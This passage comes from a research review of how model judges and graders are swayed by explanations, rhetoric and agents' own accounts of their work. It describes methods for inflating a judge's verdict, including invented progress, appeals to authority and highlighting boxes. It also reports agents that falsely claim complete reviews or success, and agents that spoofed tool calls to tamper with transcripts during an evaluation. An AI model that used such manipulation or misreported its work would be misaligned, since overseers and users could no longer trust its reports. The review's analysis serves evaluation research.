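| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

With any of the three supporting explanations, the average judge accepted about 70% of wrong answers instead of 58%, and about 87% of right answers instead of 77%. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture. The decision criterion (c), which measures a judge's overall tendency to accept or reject, moved towards acceptance for 12 of the 14 judges. Discriminability (d′), which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, rose for about half of them and fell for the rest. The criterion also moved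 towards acceptance for Kim and colleagues' human participants, by about −0.25 as estimated from their average accuracies. But they answered different questions from the model judges, so the figures can't show whether people or models are easier to sway.

The average change in d′ was close to zero, between +0.04 and +0.09. The judges weren't good at this task to begin with, as the average rates imply a starting d′ of only about 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the study can't rule out that explanations made the judges noticeably better or worse.

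When judges saw explanations, their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. For one judge, Google's Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though the judge rejected fewer wrong answers. On average, plain explanations raised the acceptance rate by 11 points for right answers and 13 points for wrong ones. At those rates, explanations would improve accuracy whenever fewer than about 46% of the answers were wrong. They would also raise an agent's benchmark score by 11 to 13 points, whatever the share of wrong answers, with no change in the agent's work.

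The effect extended beyond borderline cases. When given a supporting explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", and called 23% "definitely correct". Some of these reversals are noise, since the generic text also produced reversals, though at much lower rates (10% and 7%).

### What the controls rule out

The generic explanation made judges slightly stricter, which suggests that adding text to an answer is not enough to make them more lenient. The wording may have contributed, because the explanation ends with only "moderate confidence" in its conclusion.

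When the explanation didn't match the question, all 14 judges became stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. They evidently checked whether the explanation fit the question. A wrong answer can easily pass that check, because the model that made the mistake also writes an explanation to fit it.

The mismatched texts were about as fluent and easy to read as the supporting ones, but they implied the answer much less strongly. When Cai and colleagues measured this with a separate language model, mismatched reasoning scored 0.03 out of 1, while the supporting explanations scored between 0.49 and 0.70. Stronger support doesn't seem to matter much past some point, since chains of thought had the lowest score of the supporting texts but the largest effect on the judges.

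### Questions the judges could answer

The judges answered only 52% of the questions in the main set correctly on their own. A judge that can't answer a question has some reason to rely on an explanation, so Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanations and 77% when given persuasive ones.

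Eleven of the 14 judges became worse at catching the errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six points. The average fall was seven points, compared with 12.5 in the main set. Some of that difference comes from the easy set's higher starting rate. On the z scale used to calculate d′ and c, the falls are about 0.23 for the easy set and 0.34 for the main set. The easy set had no right answers, so we can't tell from it whether the judges became more lenient in general or less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

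A judge that can answer a question correctly may therefore not use its own answer when it grades. Even when the answers came without explanations, the judges accepted 16% of the wrong answers to easy questions, although they got only about 7% of those questions wrong themselves.

### The two exceptions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Without explanations, Pro was already one of the best judges, rejecting 61.5% of wrong answers and only 9.5% of right ones. Its criterion became stricter by about 0.12 with every supporting explanation, and by almost the same amount with the generic text. It also reacted less to mismatched reasoning than any other judge, so what the explanations claimed apparently had little effect on its judgments.

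Greater knowledge doesn't explain Pro's resistance. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the main questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for Pro, but its rejection of wrong answers fell from 40.6% to between 30% and 33%. The settings might explain the difference. The researchers used the lowest level of reasoning that each developer allowed, which was "low" for Pro and "minimal" for the other Gemini models, so Pro may have reasoned slightly more before giving a verdict. However, in a separate test, asking judges to reason first did not remove the effect of explanations.

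Luna's rejection of wrong answers rose from 28.1% to between 34% and 39%, and its d′ rose by between 0.22 and 0.50. The generic text raised its d′ by 0.29, so much of this gain did not come from the explanations' content. The improvement also rests on few cases, since ten percentage points is about ten of the 96 wrong answers. On a second set of images, Luna accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations, so it does not reliably resist persuasive explanations.

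### Better judges, and explanations inside the answer

The second set asked about objects in photographs and used explanations written by another model, Grok 4.6. The 12 judges were considerably better at this task, but plain explanations still cut their rejection of wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5% and of right answers from 13.7% to 4.0%. Based on these averages, d′ rose from roughly 1.7 to 1.9, while c fell from −0.24 to −0.78. The pattern in the main set is therefore not just a result of testing judges that had little ability to lose.

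Cai and colleagues then drew a red box around the object named in the answer. The box didn't show whether the answer was right, but the judges now rejected only 50.3% of the wrong answers. An agent could do something similar by highlighting part of a screenshot in its report.

Explanations also had a larger effect when the researchers merged them with the answer into one response. A separate explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a merged one raised it by 0.20 to 0.23. Agents often submit the result and the argument for it together in one report.

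### When reasoning is all the judge has

The judges in these tests could always look at the picture. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied judges that had to rely on memory. Ten models saw questions and answers from factual and mathematical datasets, with or without the reasoning that led to each answer. Each model had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

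The table covers Natural Questions, one of the factual datasets. Tu and colleagues report mistakes as shares of all answers, so the table converts them into separate shares of the wrong answers and the right answers. Each cell gives the acceptance rate without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers | Qwen3-8B's right answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers |
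|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 18% → 94% | 78% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was easily misled. When it judged its own model's answers and saw the reasoning behind them, it accepted 86% of the wrong ones. One question was about the woman in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account of a fan named Amanda Kessel. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly.

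Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. In one example, the answer gave 1958 as the year Toyota first came to the United States, but the reasoning included a note that some sources might give 1957, the correct year. A judge could see this hesitation only by reading the reasoning. After reading the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped accepting wrong answers in 16.6% of all cases and was newly misled in only 0.6%.

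However, the strong judges also rejected many more right answers. Calculated from the rates for Qwen3-8B's answers, d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 1.7 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude. These drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They mainly became stricter, which was enough to raise DeepSeek's agreement with the truth from 63.4% to 76.2% because 77% of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o and DeepSeek show the same pattern on the other factual dataset, HotpotQA.

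A judge can also wrongly reject an answer because its reasoning is flawed. Models usually learn from rewards for correct answers, so they can reach a correct answer through a flawed argument. Tu and colleagues point out that a judge will reject some correct answers if it rejects every answer with flawed reasoning.

The strong judges lost their advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it, and its d′ fell from about 2.5 to 0.7. Claude accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong, but they did not test this directly.

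This failure differs from the one in Cai and colleagues' study because here the judges lost discriminability. The most likely reason is that the judge had no evidence that could contradict the reasoning, whereas an image can contradict an explanation. The reasoning could also be much longer than Cai and colleagues' explanations. A proper test would vary only the judge's access to evidence.

### Coherence and factual errors

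Tu and colleagues also edited reasoning written by Qwen3-8B to see which features the judges responded to. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, including that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and that an adult skeleton typically has 206 bones. Each sentence reads well, so the edit damages coherence, although they describe it as disrupting fluency.

When these sentences came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, about where it had been without any reasoning. GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The same sentences had less effect on most judges when they came at the end. GPT-4o, for example, still accepted 39.2% of the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate barely changed in either case and stayed above 90%.

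These figures combine right and wrong answers, but they are low enough to show that the judges made many new mistakes. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones when it accepted only 18.4% overall. DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of the right ones. The inserted statement about the number of bones in the human body had no connection to whether the answer was correct, although it is reasonable to distrust reasoning that opens that way.

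Replacing the true sentences with false ones, such as a claim that a year has 100 days, generally lowered acceptance further. Qwen3-8B accepted 47.6% of the answers when all four sentences were false and placed at the start. But more errors didn't always lead to more rejections. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers with one false sentence, 7.8% with three and 23.4% with four.

### Rhetoric added to a solution

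*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed authority among the biases of model judges, along with the influence of visible reasoning steps and a failure to notice logical fallacies. Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of deliberate persuasion in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025). They had GPT-4o write maths solutions that contained errors, added short persuasive statements, and asked 14 judges to score the solutions from 0 to 5.

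The statements used seven techniques. One was an appeal to authority, the claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution. Another was an appeal to majority, the claim that about 93% of people agreed with it. The most effective was an appeal to consistency, the claim that the solution matched reasoning the judge had supported in the past.

Hwang and colleagues report that persuasive language inflated scores by up to 8% on average. The 8% is their largest single result. An appeal to consistency raised the average score given by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, from 3.88 to 4.19 on 40 competition problems. Most effects were far smaller. Across the four judges with the most detailed results, the average gain from each technique was between 0.89% and 3.55%, and these averages include only the cases in which scores went up.

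When all the cases are included, the gain from consistency is still about 3.2%, but the gain from authority drops from 2.5% to about 1.5%. Appeals to majority and to pity lowered scores slightly on average. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six sets of problems when a solution claimed majority support, and on five of the six when it claimed an expert's approval.

The judges were lenient even without rhetoric. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the unaltered wrong solutions about 4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. Partial credit may be fair for a solution with one mistake, but this leniency matters more than the extra tenth of a point from a persuasive sentence. Hwang and colleagues found larger gains, up to 10.6% for one judge, when they combined two techniques. They tested only wrong solutions, so they couldn't measure whether rhetoric also raises the scores of correct ones.

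Cai and colleagues' persuasive explanations did no better than plain ones. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and their ratings did not correlate (0.00) with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Explanations built on threats, rated the most rhetorical, reduced rejection by 15.2 points, and information-dense ones, rated the least, reduced it by 14.4. The most effective techniques also differed between judges, so an agent that learned to persuade one judge with a particular technique might have little success using it on another.

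### Challenges after the verdict

The person or program that submitted an output can also argue with the judge after a verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two chatbot responses, then questioned the choice. The 100 pairs of responses came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that test how well models follow general instructions.

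The judges changed 2 of 200 decisions when asked the same question again, and none when given a neutral request to reconsider. But when the follow-up message favoured the other response, they switched 49% of the time. These messages expressed doubt, said that outside experts disagreed, or gave reasons for the other response. Citing experts had the highest switch rate, at 74%. If the three kinds of message were equally common, the other two averaged about 37%.

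In a second run, the researchers chose which response to favour without regard to the judge's earlier decision, so the message sometimes supported that decision. The judges changed 19.4% of their decisions overall and 31.7% after an appeal to experts. But the persuasive messages didn't bring them closer to the recommended response, which they chose 51.3% of the time after a neutral request and 49.4% after a persuasive message.

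Judges must have switched away from the recommended response about as often as they switched towards it, because that share would have risen by about 19 points if every switch had been towards it. So judges sometimes abandoned a choice the message had just supported. They may have taken the challenge itself as a hint that they were wrong, without following its argument closely.

The effect on quality also depended on the setup. After appeals to experts, agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48% in the first run, but only from 63.7% to 60.5% in the second. When judges received the three kinds of message in sequence on 59 decisions, 10.2% of their choices differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts and 18.6% after the reasons. The reasons brought many judges back to their original choice.

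False authority can also make a judge reject good work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect an agent's work. The agent had migrated a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But a note from a supposed expert had wrongly flagged the run beforehand, and the judge deferred to it and failed the agent. The score dropped from 0.99 without the note to 0.70 with it.

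### Why rhetoric matters in some tests and not others

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compare different things. Hwang and colleagues' judges always saw a full worked solution, so the study measures what a persuasive sentence adds to an existing justification. Cai and colleagues compared each explanation with no explanation. In their results, a plain explanation has a large effect and rhetoric adds nothing to it, which is compatible with the small gains Hwang and colleagues found.

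An appeal to consistency raised scores in Hwang and colleagues' study by about 0.11 points out of 5, or 0.02 of the full scale. An explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers in Cai and colleagues' study by about 0.14 of the scale, roughly six times as much. A shift of 0.02 would rarely turn a rejection into an acceptance, so it would be very hard to detect in accept-or-reject verdicts.

Cai and colleagues also used fairly mild rhetoric. No technique scored above 3 out of 5 for persuasive language, and they instructed GPT-5.4 mini to keep the original evidence. Their correlation is therefore weak evidence about the effects of blatant manipulation.

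The findings on appeals to authority are harder to reconcile. GPT-4o usually marked a solution down for claiming an expert's approval, yet it and its smaller version often changed their verdicts when a follow-up message said that experts disagreed. One possible reason is that a student has an obvious interest in claiming an expert's approval, while the follow-up message comes from the person the model is supposed to help. The tasks also differ. A maths solution has an error to find, but there may be no clear fact about which of two chatbot responses is better, so an expert's opinion can matter more. Dutta and Moharir's data fit this second explanation, since the switch rate was 75% on pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed and 43% on the others.

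For agents, this suggests that an ordinary, relevant explanation is a bigger risk than flattery or appeals to pity. A filter that removed persuasive language would leave most of the effect in place. An agent that can reply to its judge poses a separate risk, because an appeal to authority may then work better than an argument.

### Judges that resist good arguments

A judge can also fail by being too hard to persuade. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the quality of arguments on subjective questions, harmful claims and misinformation. Their dataset has 27,756 arguments for and against various positions. The models gave a bare assertion that agreed with what they had learned in training a higher score than a well-made argument that contradicted it, even when instructed to judge only the rhetoric.

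In 88% of the cases that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model identified the argument as weak but raised its score anyway because the conclusion matched its beliefs. The same bias appeared in fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging. Fine-tuning a model on beliefs about a fictional character also produced the bias on that topic, which is good evidence that learned beliefs cause it. The bias grew most during direct preference optimisation.

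The same judge can have both this fault and plausibility capture, although they may look like opposites. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation moves a judge less when the judge already has a strong opinion, so a judge can be captured by a plausible explanation when it is unsure and ignore a good one when it is confident. If an explanation doubles the odds that an answer is right, a judge that was at 50% moves to 67%, but a judge that was 95% certain the answer was wrong still gives it less than a 10% chance of being right.

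Ignoring an argument is sensible if the judge's belief is correct. A persuasive case for a false medical claim, for example, shouldn't raise the claim's accuracy score. Ignoring the argument is a fault when the judge has to assess something other than accuracy, as in Zahraei and colleagues' study, or when the belief is wrong or out of date. An agent might accurately explain that a company has changed its refund policy, but the judge might reject the report because it learned the old policy in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents a related failure, in which prior knowledge keeps judges from reliably following the reference answer they are given.

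Being swayed by bad explanations and ignoring good ones lead to opposite mistakes, so a test for one fault can miss the other. A judge that rarely changes its verdict after reading an explanation will look robust if the test contains only wrong answers. Checking whether it also ignores good explanations requires right answers that the judge initially rejects.

### How persuadable a judge should be

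Courts face this problem too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) notes that a legal decision-maker has to hear both sides and be open to changing their mind, since a hearing isn't fair if they have already decided. But a judge who always sides with the better advocate isn't deciding the case on its merits.

One test used 15 appeals that had divided the courts, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissenting opinion shows that competent experts disagreed, so there is no undisputed right answer. Language models of varying skill argued each side, and other models read the facts and the arguments and decided the case. The facts and the law stay the same, so if a judge's decision changes when a weaker advocate replaces a stronger one, the change must come from the advocacy.

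The choice of countries also allows a comparison between American and Irish cases. Models' training data probably contains much more American law than Irish law, so their initial judgments of American cases may be firmer and harder to change. If those judgments are instead easier to change, the models may be responding to the legal substance of the arguments, which they can interpret better in American cases.

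The method measures how much a judge's decisions depend on the advocates, but not how much they should. A better lawyer may win by finding a better legal argument, and a good judge ought to respond to that. Comparing models with people doesn't show how much influence is appropriate either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has models judge whether a reply would change the view expressed in a post, and scores them against what changed people's minds. A model could score well by being persuaded by the same bad arguments as people.

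Agent work often has a right answer, so an evaluator can set a clearer standard. The evaluator could have a skilled and an unskilled writer explain the same outputs, then compare the judge's verdicts separately for right and wrong outputs. A useful skilled explanation would help the judge accept more of the right outputs without accepting more of the wrong ones. By that standard, the average judge in Cai and colleagues' study was too easily persuaded, because plain explanations raised its acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than its acceptance of right ones.

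## Judging agents with the agent's own account of its work

The judge in the Beppu case accepted a claim even though its screenshots disproved it. *Gaming the Judge*, the January 2026 study that describes the case, measured how often judges make this kind of mistake. The researchers collected 800 runs by web agents and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning beside each action, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models judged the runs with the original reasoning and with the rewritten version.

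### Changes of style and false claims

The researchers used five kinds of rewriting. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more deliberate. The other three added misleading content: progress the agent hadn't made, website problems that hadn't occurred, or an interpretation of the task that made the agent's actions look appropriate.

Changes of style typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, and sounding deliberate had less effect than sounding confident. False claims of progress had the largest effect, raising the rate by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. GPT-4o accepted 42% of the failed runs it had originally caught.

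| Judge | What the rewriting added | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | False progress | 29.2% | 56.5% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Invented website problems | 15.6% | 23.4% | 50% |
| o4-mini | Invented website problems | 6.4% | 13.9% | 117% |

The study's headline increase of "up to 90%" is relative, like those in the last column. It doesn't mean that judges accepted 90% of failed runs or that the rate rose by 90 percentage points. Relative increases also make strict judges look worse than they are. The rate for o4-mini more than doubled but was still lower than Claude Sonnet 4's rate before any rewriting.

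A test on ordinary runs would not have shown which judges were easiest to mislead. GPT-4o, GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, on the original runs. But false claims of progress raised Claude's false positive rate by only about 7.5 points.

The ground truth is less certain for the 500 runs that GPT-5 labelled than for the 300 that experts had labelled for *AgentRewardBench*. One person checked GPT-5's labels on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. But the other models' scores in that check imply that at most four of the 50 runs were successes, compared with 55% of the full set, so the check is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 labels a success as a failure. If GPT-5 often makes that mistake, some of the judges' apparent false positives were correct. A judge would probably have accepted many of those runs before the rewriting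 too, so the increases in the false-positive rates are more reliable than the rates.

### How the judges went wrong

The researchers found four recurring mistakes in cases where a judge had correctly failed a run and then passed the rewritten version. The first is trusting the explanation over the evidence, as the Beppu judge did.

Some judges changed what the task required. One task asked for a home's sale price, which the agent never gave, but the judge passed the run after the rewritten text stressed the agent's careful analysis. Other judges mistook effort for completion, such as when an agent looked at only some of the relevant results but the text described a systematic search. Judges also accepted excuses. When an agent failed to identify a hotel and sent a contact form instead, the judge treated this as a success.

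The first mistake requires the judge to be wrong about what happened. In the other three, a judge could know exactly what the agent did and still pass the run, because the text had lowered the judge's standard for success.

The researchers also tested whether the judges were just bad at reading screenshots. They replaced the screenshots with text captions written by GPT-5-mini and used GPT-4o as the judge. False claims of progress raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points with captions, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. Difficulty with images may explain some of the effect, but most of it remained with captions. But a caption can leave out the detail that disproves a claim, so the judge may not always have had the evidence it needed.

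### Two agents with different instructions

In a smaller test, the agents wrote the misleading text themselves. The researchers ran two GPT-5-mini agents on 50 web tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to use confident language and describe any problems as minor. The two agents had nearly the same true success rate, but as judges, GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9 points.

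The instructions could also have changed what the agents did, so the researchers held actions fixed in the main experiment. Equal success rates don't rule out such a change, because the confident agent may have failed in ways that were harder to notice.

The judges would also have overrated an agent that wrote plainly. GPT-4o's error rates on the main dataset imply that it would overestimate a true success rate of 50% by about 10 points, and one of 30% by about 18 points. The confident language therefore probably accounts for only part of the 20-point gap.

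### Later tests of judges

All nine judges are models from 2025 or earlier. Cai and colleagues found plausibility capture in newer models too, but those models judged single answers rather than an agent's whole run.

The closest thing to a replication is Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of customer-service agents. The agents handled simulated requests, such as changing a flight or refunding an order, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote messages that admitted failure to confidently claim success. This changed the judges' verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also from 2025 or earlier, so the test doesn't show how current models would respond.

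Advani also examined the agents' original messages, without any rewriting. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent's last message claimed an action it had not completed, which he calls false success. He identified these messages by their wording, and his labels agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failed runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, but other differences between the tasks could explain this.

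Advani concludes that confident language misled the judges, but this can't fully explain why they rated false successes as more complete than failures the agent had admitted. When he removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs, the best of five judges separated false successes from real ones only a little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.61). With the full record, the best score was 0.58. These judges were poor at working out whether the agent had done the task, with or without its claims.

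Agents that confidently claimed success were also usually right in this setting. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, about 93% of such claims were true. A judge can therefore have good reason to learn to trust these messages, yet miss nearly every false claim of success by doing so.

Some failures are not visible in an agent's final message. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, introduced faults into successful runs by a simulated support agent. Four types of fault left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. These flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults, because it flagged the matching fault-free runs, whose text was identical, equally often.

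### Claims of work the agent did not do

These experiments show how misleading text affects judges, but evaluators also need to know how often agents write it without being told to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 recent models. Each agent was asked to review a collection of files, for example to find security flaws in a billing service or errors in a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how it had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to process in full.

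They define an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its transcript shows it didn't do. The definition doesn't require judging the agent's intentions, and an agent can overclaim even if its conclusions are right.

Smyth and colleagues used the record of tool calls to check which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of covered files. Each collection also contained planted defects, which show how an incomplete review harmed the user.

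| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in just over half of those incomplete runs and did not mention the missed files in another 27%. Every model misled the user in most of its incomplete runs, but in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 10%, but did not mention the gap in 66%.

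A claim of a complete review is weak evidence in this setting. Even if every agent that covered all the files said so, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would be true. Across all runs, the rate of full coverage is 32%. The claim's likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1.9, even though the claim is simply about which files the agent opened.

The gaps mattered because agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 2% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap at least warned the user, but they missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the share of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

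These rates are not estimates for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues built only five collections and made them large and interconnected, partly because simpler ones did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on versions of Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Studies of real use avoid that problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers agreed to share. They took one report from each session and kept 435 that described the agent's work. One researcher labeled each report by comparing it with the record of the preceding work, and another verified the labels.

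Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so some of these claims may have been true. Their results for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims they labelled were unfaithful.

This is far higher than the 1.7% of pull requests that Gong and colleagues' rule flagged as badly inconsistent, probably mainly because the two studies used different definitions. Gong and colleagues compared a description as a whole with the code, while Yang and colleagues counted a report if any one claim failed, including claims that a fix worked. Such a claim can be false even when the agent describes its edits accurately.

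One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another agent reported that its fix was running and healthy in production, but the health check had run on the previous version. Reviewers who saw the tests or the health check might have trusted these reports more, although neither supported what the agent claimed.

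Yang and colleagues studied the types of false claim agents make, using 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

Users don't challenge every false claim. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 search 20,574 coding sessions for problems that developers had objected to. Of the 16,118 problems it found, 22.6%, or about 3,600, involved an agent misreporting its own work. The search therefore found objections to misreports in at most 18% of sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of their sample, though they checked only one report per session. Their definition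 is broader and only some of the sessions come from the same source, but the gap suggests that many misreports go unchallenged.

Tang and colleagues also found that problems overall became less common over time, while misreporting made up a growing share of those that remained. Misreporting itself may not have become more common. They note that Claude models produced about 95% of the responses they annotated in SWE-chat, so the 37% figure mostly describes agents built on one company's models.

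### Checks by developers and outside evaluators

AI developers also look for this behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a summary of Anthropic's card for that earlier model, the blogger thezvi writes that honesty had improved considerably, especially in agent tasks.

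METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and reports more cheating on its hardest tasks. Its findings also raise doubts about whether transcripts reliably record what agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face systems. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that some of these agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

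Most of the studies above compare what an agent says with the record of what it did. This comparison works only if the agent can't alter the record. *Gaming the Judge* uses web agents partly because they could not manipulate the environment. It cautions that the results may not carry over to agents that run code or edit files.

### Graders who had already done the research

A grader who knows a task well depends less on the agent's account of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

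They confidently rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in its data. When none worked, it concluded that no such signals could help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were real but did not support the general claim.

Model reviewers found many of the same weaknesses as the experts but were more lenient. The agent's own reviewing tool mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts clearly rejected the work, and it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, even though their other reviewers were far more critical.

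The graders found the papers badly written and so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agents had done. Because the papers were not persuasive, the study did not test whether experts resist persuasion. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no misrepresented results in the final drafts. Subagents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the problem each time.

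The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether these graders would have accepted good work. It covers only two papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading takes experts days.

Less informed graders may be easier to satisfy. One of three AI-written papers submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold in blind review. A different system wrote those papers, so the results aren't directly comparable. But blind reviewers have less time and often less expertise. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

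### Why agents misreport their work

None of these field studies can show whether agents write misleading reports because graders rewarded such reports during training. They record what agents wrote after training, but not how graders scored each kind of report during it.

Graders are a plausible cause, because training on approval discourages admissions that lower a rating. Smyth and colleagues say that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The remedy may not have carried over to long reviews, or graders may not have been the only cause.

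Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training may never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. If the training tasks were easy enough for the agent to complete all the work it reported, accurate graders would have rewarded every claim of completion. The agent might then keep making that claim when a task became too long or tedious to finish. Some misreports may be ordinary mistakes, such as the agent losing track of which files it has read.

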